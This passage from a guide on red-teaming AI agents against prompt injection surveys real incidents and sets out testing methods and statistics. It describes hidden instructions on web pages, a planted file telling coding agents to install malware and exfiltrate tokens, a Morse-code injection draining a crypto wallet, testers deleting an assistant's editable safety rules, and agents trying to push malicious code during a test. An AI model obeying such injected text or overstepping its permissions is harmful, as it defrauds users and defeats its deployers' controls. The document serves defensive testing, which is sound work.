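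Security companies report more serious attempts. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes 22 techniques on live websites, with aims including unauthorised payments and data destruction. One page advertised military glasses with a fake discount and contained hidden instructions for an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working on a real advertising reviewer. It grades attacks by the attacker's intent because it can seldom observe whether they succeed. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that another vendor, Forcepoint, found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports attempts in March 2026 to manipulate the company's AI detection systems in this way, through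 scripts on its own platform.

By the summer, attempts seemed to be growing quickly. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents. SmarterArticles quotes figures from the security firm Check Point, whose detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of all the prompts it observed. At that rate, an assistant that processed 100 prompts a month would encounter about one injection a month, as assumed in the example above. But a detection isn't always an attack, as Google's false matches show, and Check Point sells protection against these attacks.

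Prompt injections can come from established companies as well as criminals. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud had been sending agents prompts that asked for local data and their operating instructions. The company described this as a measure against abuse and promised to stop. A deployer that marks a large supplier's content as trusted would have let those prompts in.

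Some attacks have reached working agents. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes a file that the company Forever Security found in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like engineering notes and had the name that coding agents look for to find instructions. It contained instructions to install malware and send out the tokens that keep a user logged in. Forever Security stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage, then reproduced it with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Websites can often put files in the Downloads folder without asking, which makes it an input source that few deployers would think to list.

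The best-documented loss came in May 2026. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) reports that an attacker used a Morse code message on X to trick two agents, xAI's Grok and the crypto agent Bankrbot, into transferring tokens worth $150,000–$200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker had first given the Grok-linked wallet a digital collectible, which unlocked the agent's transfer tools. According to Bankr's founder, nobody at xAI administered the wallet. About 80% of the money has since been returned.

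One theft can't show how common such losses are, but a trigger based only on the deployer's own decisions would have missed this one, because an outsider switched on the dangerous tool. Suppliers can also change a tool without the customer's involvement. Ox Security found that 67% of MCP servers ran on their publisher's own infrastructure, where a customer can't check the code. A company that relies on a trigger should therefore regularly compare what its agent can do now with what it could do at the last test, no matter who made the changes.

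### A graded set of triggers

No single condition works for every version of the assistant, but a company can combine them, using paths to decide whether a change matters, the possible harm to decide how thorough the test should be, and scale to decide when to repeat it. The scale in the table is an inference from the evidence above, not a regulator's rule. Each step conflicts with at least one of the four views of how to protect agents.

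| Change | Response | Who would dispute it |
|---|---|---|
| No new path, such as a calculator or a reworded summary | Rerun a static test | Supporters of adaptive testing, because new wording can create a weakness that old attacks miss |
| A new path that can do only small or reversible harm, or a different model behind existing paths | Run an automated adaptive test on the affected paths | Supporters of platform protections, because the vendor has already attacked the model with better tools |
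| The first path to serious harm, such as payments to new accounts, private mail to strangers, or code with network access | Hold a formal red-team exercise before launch | Supporters of limiting access first, who would close the path and test the limit |
| A wider path to serious harm, such as a new source, a higher payment limit or ten times as many mailboxes | Repeat the formal exercise on the affected paths | Supporters of platform protections, because the same safeguards cover every mailbox |
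| A successful attack, or 12 months without a formal test, for any agent with a path to serious harm | Repeat the formal exercise | Supporters of adaptive testing, who would consider 12 months too long when attacks change every few weeks |

Supporters of fixed rules would object that a team in a hurry could interpret the word "serious" to suit itself. The company can address this by defining the term, with an amount of money and a list of data, before anyone proposes a new tool. For instance, it might count any path as serious if one month's attacks could cost more than $50,000 or expose a customer's private messages. The tenfold rise in mailboxes is also a matter of judgement. A company with a shared daily payment limit could reasonably wait for a larger rise, because more mailboxes wouldn't increase its worst loss by much.

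A new model behind a payment tool is the hardest change to classify. The table lists an automated test for it, since vendors release models too often for a formal exercise each time. If attacks succeed clearly more often in that test than they did against the previous model, the company should treat the change as a wider path and bring in skilled attackers.

On this scale, the stage 1 assistant needs no formal exercise as long as its images and links stay blocked. At stage 2 it needs one if it can open any web address, because an email could then make it send private mail to an attacker's site. If the company restricts the addresses, an automated test and a check of the restriction are enough. The company has the same choice at stage 3, where it can limit the agent to approved recipients, and at stage 4, where it can fix the list of payees and run code in a sandbox without network access.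 A company that accepted all these limits could reach stage 4 without a formal exercise. It would need one as soon as it lifted any of them, even if only to pay a new supplier the same day.

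## What a formal test must include, and what it can establish

Suppose the company now wants its stage 4 email assistant to pay new suppliers on the day their invoices arrive, so it needs a formal red-teaming exercise before launch. The company has to decide what the testers will attack, what counts as a failure and how much confidence a pass would justify.

### Mapping what the assistant can do

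The testers start by listing every source, sink and permission. They should work from the running system, because design documents describe only what the team meant to build. *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), an article by ZwillGen, a law firm that assesses agents, reports that this step often reveals more capability than the product team intended. For example, a feature that lets an agent inspect files or install a helper program can let it do much more when combined with other tools.

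In one example, ZwillGen's testers took over the backend of a consumer assistant. According to a July 2026 write-up on Mondaq, the assistant's safety rules were ordinary text files, and the account it ran under could edit them. After the testers removed the rules, the assistant helped more readily with planning attacks. They also had it write an email with a hidden instruction meant to hijack another user's agent. They didn't carry out the assistant's attack plan, so the exercise doesn't show whether the plan would have worked. When ZwillGen revised its own page in August, it replaced the description of this assistant with patterns from several systems. The case is therefore better as an illustration of the flaw than as evidence of how common it is.

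The email assistant's testers should check which files and settings its account can change. If the assistant can edit its own payment limit, so can an attacker who controls it.

The testers then build a copy of the assistant with test mailboxes and a simulated bank. The copy should have the same tools, permissions and standing instructions, but no route to real suppliers. In July 2026, agents in a cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. A test therefore needs network limits and live monitoring.

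### Hard limits and measured rates

Next, the company chooses the outcomes it wants to prevent. The finance manager should help, since the testers may not know which payments would harm the company most.

A hard limit is a rule that ordinary software enforces whatever the model decides, such as a cap of $50,000 a day on payments to new accounts. Hard limits should make some of these outcomes impossible. Other outcomes depend on the model's judgement, such as whether it pays a forged invoice for $900.

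A single breach of a hard limit, such as a payment cap, fails the exercise. The model's behaviour varies from run to run, so the testers measure how often attacks on it succeed and compare that rate with a maximum the company set beforehand. Combining the two results in one score would be misleading, because the score could be 99% even if 1 in 100 attempts to exceed the payment cap had succeeded.

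A test plan for the assistant might include these cases:

| Attacker's text | Harm sought | Evidence of success | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large invoice from a supposed new supplier | Payment above the daily cap | Simulated bank's ledger | Must never happen |
| Small invoice from the same supplier | Payment to the attacker below the cap | Simulated bank's ledger | Measured rate |
| Disguised code in an attachment | Connection to an outside site from the code sandbox | Network log | Must never happen |
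| Web page about a supplier | Private mail sent to a stranger | Outgoing mail log | Measured rate |
| Email with a false "fact" about the user's payment rules | A false note that affects a later session | Saved notes, then the ledger | Measured rate |
| Email that the user pastes into a request | Calendar invitation containing private details | Calendar record | Measured rate |

Testers could easily overlook the pasted email, because the text comes from the user. Damianakis and Psounis cite a finding by Anthropic that early versions of a model trained to recognise injections in tool results became more likely to follow instructions in pasted text. A company that tested only incoming mail would miss that weakness.

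Testers can check the hard limits by sending tool calls themselves, without the model. They might try a payment one cent over the cap, twenty smaller payments at the same moment, a payment in another currency, and a change to the cap itself. Ordinary software usually gives the same answer every time, so most of these checks need few repetitions. The simultaneous payments need more because the result can depend on timing.

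### What the attackers know and how long they may try

The threat model should state what the attackers know, what they see after each attempt and how many attempts they get. The likely attacker here is an outsider who can send email but can't see the assistant's tool calls. Giving the testers only that much access would be realistic, but they will usually learn more in the same time if they can also read the assistant's instructions and tool calls. The report should record this extra access so that nobody mistakes the testers' success rate for a forecast of how often real attacks will succeed.

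A pass criterion is incomplete without an attempt limit, because whether an agent passes can depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used Google's Gemini 4 Argon to attack several models, including itself. Argon was the most robust defender, resisting 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries but only 66% when it could use its full budget. With a pass mark of 80%, Argon would pass on the smaller budget and fail on the larger one.

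A weak attacker can also make a vulnerable agent look safe. In the same study, an existing attack from a framework called Prompt Siren succeeded in only 2 of 80 scenarios, and giving it more or fewer turns didn't seem to help. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that some attack methods that learn by trial and error find no successful attacks on leading models. These methods learn from their successes, so they can't improve without any.

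Testers can guard against this by first attacking a version of the assistant with its defences switched off or running on a model known to be weak. If their attacks fail there too, a clean result on the real assistant is little evidence that it is secure. This check takes a few extra runs, and the company should insist on it.

The exercise should use both automated and human attackers, since each finds attacks that the other misses. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, tested a defence that turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. Without that defence, fixed attack templates succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1.5% of AgentDojo cases. The researchers then pooled the attacks found by two automated attackers and seven human experts and replayed them all. On the banking tasks, the combined success rate was 97.6% without the defence and 9.5%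 with it. The fixed templates and the pooled attacks ran on different sets of tasks, but that probably explains little of the gap between 1.5% and 97.6%.

The email assistant's testers can use the same procedure. They run the automated attackers on every path, give the experts the results to build on, and replay every successful attack against the version the company plans to launch. An attack found through the inbox may also work through a web page.

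### Attacks built for the agent's own tools

A standard list of attacks doesn't cover the tools a company wrote for itself. Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond Jailbreaks* (2026) is a vendor's own account of what such a list can miss. The company tested a finance agent it had built for research, which could verify users, check balances, withdraw funds and run database queries. A scan with a generic attack library gave the agent a risk score of 11 out of 100, or "low".

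Palo Alto Networks then used a program that questioned the agent about its tools, database and restrictions before writing any attacks. The risk score rose to 71. On the fifth attempt, a prompt written as a movie scene got the agent to ignore errors from its balance checks, and the agent reported moving $440,000 across 88 wallets. In another attack, the agent revealed three other users' balances and transactions for a supposed forensic investigation.

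Palo Alto Networks sells this kind of test. It attributes the rise from 11 to 71 to persistent, adaptive attempts as well as knowledge of the agent, so the rise doesn't show how much the knowledge contributed. The attacker was also a user talking to the agent directly, so the example is a poor guide to emails from strangers. It is still useful evidence against relying on a single risk score. Even in the generic scan, about 20% of the prompt injections worked, but the agent was rated "low" because the library mainly tested whether it would produce harmful content.

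The email assistant has the same problem if one of its tools is called "update supplier". A generic list might include demands to send money to a stranger, which the assistant would probably refuse, but not a polite request to correct a supplier's bank details. Testers who have read the tool's code would start with that request.

Popular testing software can also leave out the tools. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) examined PyRIT, a free Microsoft toolkit that can send a model long sequences of adaptive attacks and score the replies. PyRIT doesn't itself model an agent's state, permissions or tool execution, so any roles or permissions in its tests are simulated. It can help testers find wording that persuades the model, but they have to connect it to the real assistant to learn whether the payment system would refuse the payment.

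### Counting real effects and distinct weaknesses

An attack on an agent succeeds when it changes something, such as the bank ledger or the outgoing mail log. The agent's reply is poor evidence of this, because it can describe a payment that was never made or omit one that was. Palo Alto Networks checked its logs to confirm that the wallet balances had changed. Testers should keep the attack text, the tool calls, the logs and the times so that an engineer can reproduce each finding.

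In *Securing AI agents* (2026), the consulting firm Milliman describes building a fictional travel assistant for Cornwall and having the security company DeepKeep attack it. One finding, labelled "financial loss", was that the assistant confirmed a free hotel night after receiving a fake system instruction and a story about personal hardship. The table of findings doesn't show whether the booking changed, so a reader can't tell whether the hotel would have lost money or a customer would have received a false promise.

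A false promise can be expensive too. According to Milliman, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a fare its chatbot had invented. A test of the email assistant should count an email promising a refund as a real effect once it reaches the outgoing mail log. A worrying sentence in the assistant's private notes should count only if it changes what the assistant does later.

Testers also need to avoid counting the same weakness more than once. Two of Milliman's nine findings, for example, describe persuading the assistant to add a column to its database. Automated attackers can produce thousands of such duplicates.

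*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most effective new attack hijacked a small model in 19 of 40 tasks after retraining on 7,132 working attacks, but in only 11 after retraining on 4,282. The team, from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, collected the larger set with the tool PISmith, which beat the original model on 69% of 560 practice tasks. The smaller set came from RL-Hammer, which succeeded on 33%.

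To check whether each tool was just rewording a few tricks, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each attack redirected the agent, and grouped the descriptions into strategies. One strategy was to claim that the user's task was finished and present the attacker's task as the next step. Each tool kept finding working attacks, but the strategies in its collection soon stopped getting better at explaining attacks from outside the collection, because the tool was mostly rewording ideas it had already used.

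The researchers also built a tool that earned an extra reward when a successful attack used a new strategy. It found 8,299 working attacks, more than either of the other tools. After a model was trained on these attacks, the most effective unseen attack hijacked it in only 8 of 40 tasks. A large collection therefore isn't a bad sign if the attacks are varied.

The difference between PISmith and RL-Hammer, eight tasks out of 40, could be partly chance. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with another model and another training method. PISmith's collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but in two of those three the difference was only one or two tasks. The result for the variety-seeking tool is more convincing, since its collection gave the best defence in all four. The researchers haven't checked their grading of strategies against human judgement, and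 they don't claim that repetition explains the whole difference.

The email assistant's testers should group successful attacks by source, sink and technique. If 300 emails all claim that the user's task is finished and then ask for a payment, the testers have found only one weakness. The company would learn more about what to fix from ten emails that use five techniques to reach three sinks. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which a search that kept refining successful attacks had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that kept exploring had a success rate of 40.0% and found 81.

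### Grading what the testers find

The company should grade each weakness by the harm it allows, whether anyone can undo that harm, what an attacker needs to exploit it, and how often the attack works. Harm should usually come first. An attack that works once in 200 attempts but pays a criminal $40,000 is more serious than one that works nine times in ten but only reschedules a meeting.

The grade shows how urgent a fix is, but the kind of fix depends on the cause. ZwillGen separates causes into ordinary security flaws, unsafe model behaviour, faults in how the system coordinates its steps, and product designs that create security risks. If the assistant can raise its own payment cap, engineers should remove that permission instead of training the model not to use it. If users approve payments without seeing the account number, the company needs an approval screen that shows it.

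### What a clean result means

After the fixes, the testers may find no successful attacks at all. That doesn't mean the success rate is zero, and a simple calculation shows how high it could still be. With a chance $p$ of success per trial, $n$ independent trials all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

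$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above the bound, at least one attack would have succeeded in more than 95% of such tests.

| Independent trials with no success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 129 trials are the scenarios in Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 5, and attackers succeeded in none of them with auto mode on. They had ten attempts at each scenario, so the 2.3% is an upper bound on the share of similar scenarios that they would beat within ten attempts. Counting all 1,290 attempts as separate trials would give a bound of about 0.2%, but that would be wrong because attempts at the same scenario aren't independent.

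When Anthropic switched the safeguards off, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. This makes the clean result more informative, because it shows that the attackers could succeed and that the safeguards evidently made a difference.

The bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, and rewordings of one trick barely count as separate trials. Real criminals also don't choose their attacks at random from the testers' list. The calculation allows for chance in the sample, but not for kinds of attack the testers never thought of.

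Even a low upper bound on the attack success rate can leave a large risk at scale. If a thousand mailboxes each received one attack a month, a success rate of 2.3% would mean 23 hijackings a month. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, testers would need about 300 independent trials in which every attack failed. If one attack in the 300 succeeded, the upper bound would rise to about 1.6%.

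The company must therefore decide beforehand how many trials to run and how many successes to accept. If it keeps adding trials until the result looks good enough, the bound no longer holds. For the worst losses, it should rely on the payment cap, which limits the damage whatever the true success rate is.

### Costs, testers and bug bounties

Zhang and colleagues give one of the few public prices for expert red-teaming. Their seven human red-teamers spent 144 hours in total attacking four models on banking tasks, which cost about $20,000, or roughly $140 an hour. Red-teaming the email assistant would cover more tools but only one model, so it could cost a similar amount. The company would also have to pay for the test copy, the engineers' time and the retest.

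Some vendors advertise far lower prices. Toloka's *We red-teamed an AI agent in 4 hours* claims a $720 test of an enterprise assistant, covering eight categories of attack. The page also lists 302 security specialists, but $720 is less than $3 for each of them, so it can't have paid for sustained work by them all. A cheap test may still catch obvious weaknesses before a company pays for a longer one.

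Between them, the testers must be able to write persuasive injections, understand the payment and mail systems, and judge whether an apparent success did real harm. The company's own staff can do the work if they have these skills and don't report to the manager who wants to launch. The people who built the assistant should explain it to the testers, but builders tend to test for the failures they already expect.

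Hiring an outside firm doesn't guarantee independence, because a firm that also sells a remedy benefits when its tests find many problems the remedy can solve. DeepKeep, which found the weaknesses in Milliman's travel assistant, also sells a firewall for AI agents. Milliman's paper reports that this firewall blocked 94% of attacks and only 4% of legitimate requests, which met the agreed criteria.

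The firewall's result is also less reassuring than it looks. An attacker with ten independent attempts would have a 46% chance of getting past a firewall that misses 6% of attacks. Milliman tested it only on what users typed, although in one of the paper's examples, a hotel owner plants a false safety notice in a database and the assistant repeats it when a user asks an innocent question. A firewall that checks only the user's question would not catch this attack. The email assistant's attacker is rarely its user, so testing only what users type would miss the main danger.

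The company can reduce such conflicts by writing the pass criterion itself, paying the tester a fixed fee and asking for the raw logs. If the tester recommends its own product, someone else should test whether the product works.

A bug bounty pays outsiders for each weakness they report. It can attract people with unusual ideas and continue after launch, when a one-time exercise has ended. But a bounty that produces no reports is hard to interpret, because the company may not know how many people tried or which tools they attacked. The rule of three doesn't apply without a count of failed attempts. Participants would also need a safe copy of the assistant, so that a successful attack doesn't take real money.

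A bounty may also start too late to inform a launch decision. Anthropic has run live bounties against its newest models and reported the results in earlier system cards, but it was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published that model's card. A company that needs a decision before launch should commission a formal exercise and use the bounty to look for whatever the exercise missed.

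### Fixing and retesting

A retest should repeat the attacks that worked and add new ones the engineers haven't seen. Otherwise the engineers may block particular phrases without removing the weakness. In the experiment that compared the refining and exploring searches, three defences removed between 7% and 19% of the distinct vulnerabilities, but none reduced the number of attack methods that worked. The defence that lowered the success rate most wasn't the one that removed the most vulnerabilities.

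The retest also has to include normal tasks. He and colleagues found that one way of training a small Llama model to resist attacks cut the share of normal tasks the model completed from 40% to 15%. An email assistant that refuses every invoice would pass any test of payment fraud, but the company would soon switch it off or loosen its defences. To pass, the assistant should therefore also have to pay a minimum share of legitimate invoices correctly.

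Once the assistant is in use, the company can save time by repeating only the parts of the exercise that a change affects:

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New tool | Attacks from every source that can reach the tool, plus any hard limits on it |
| New data source | Attacks placed in that source and aimed at every serious sink |
| New model | Saved attacks and new automated attacks on every path to serious harm |
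| Wider permissions | The new limits, plus attacks that would exploit the extra access |

The company's triggers for formal testing decide which of these retests also need human attackers.

A newer or more capable model still needs the retest. In Anthropic's browser test without added safeguards, 0.93% of hijacking attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 and 3.70% against the newer Opus 5. With auto mode on, no attempt succeeded against either. Upgrading from Sonnet 5 to Opus 5 would have made an assistant easier to hijack if the company relied mainly on the model's own resistance, but a company with comparable safeguards might have noticed no change.

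Small differences between test results can mislead. When Anthropic added its injection scanner to Opus 5 in a computer-use test without extended thinking, the measured attack success rate rose from 0.39% to 0.43%, a difference of one success in 2,800 attempts. A company testing an agent should record the counts from every test as well as the percentages, so that it doesn't reject a good model or approve a bad one because of one chance result.
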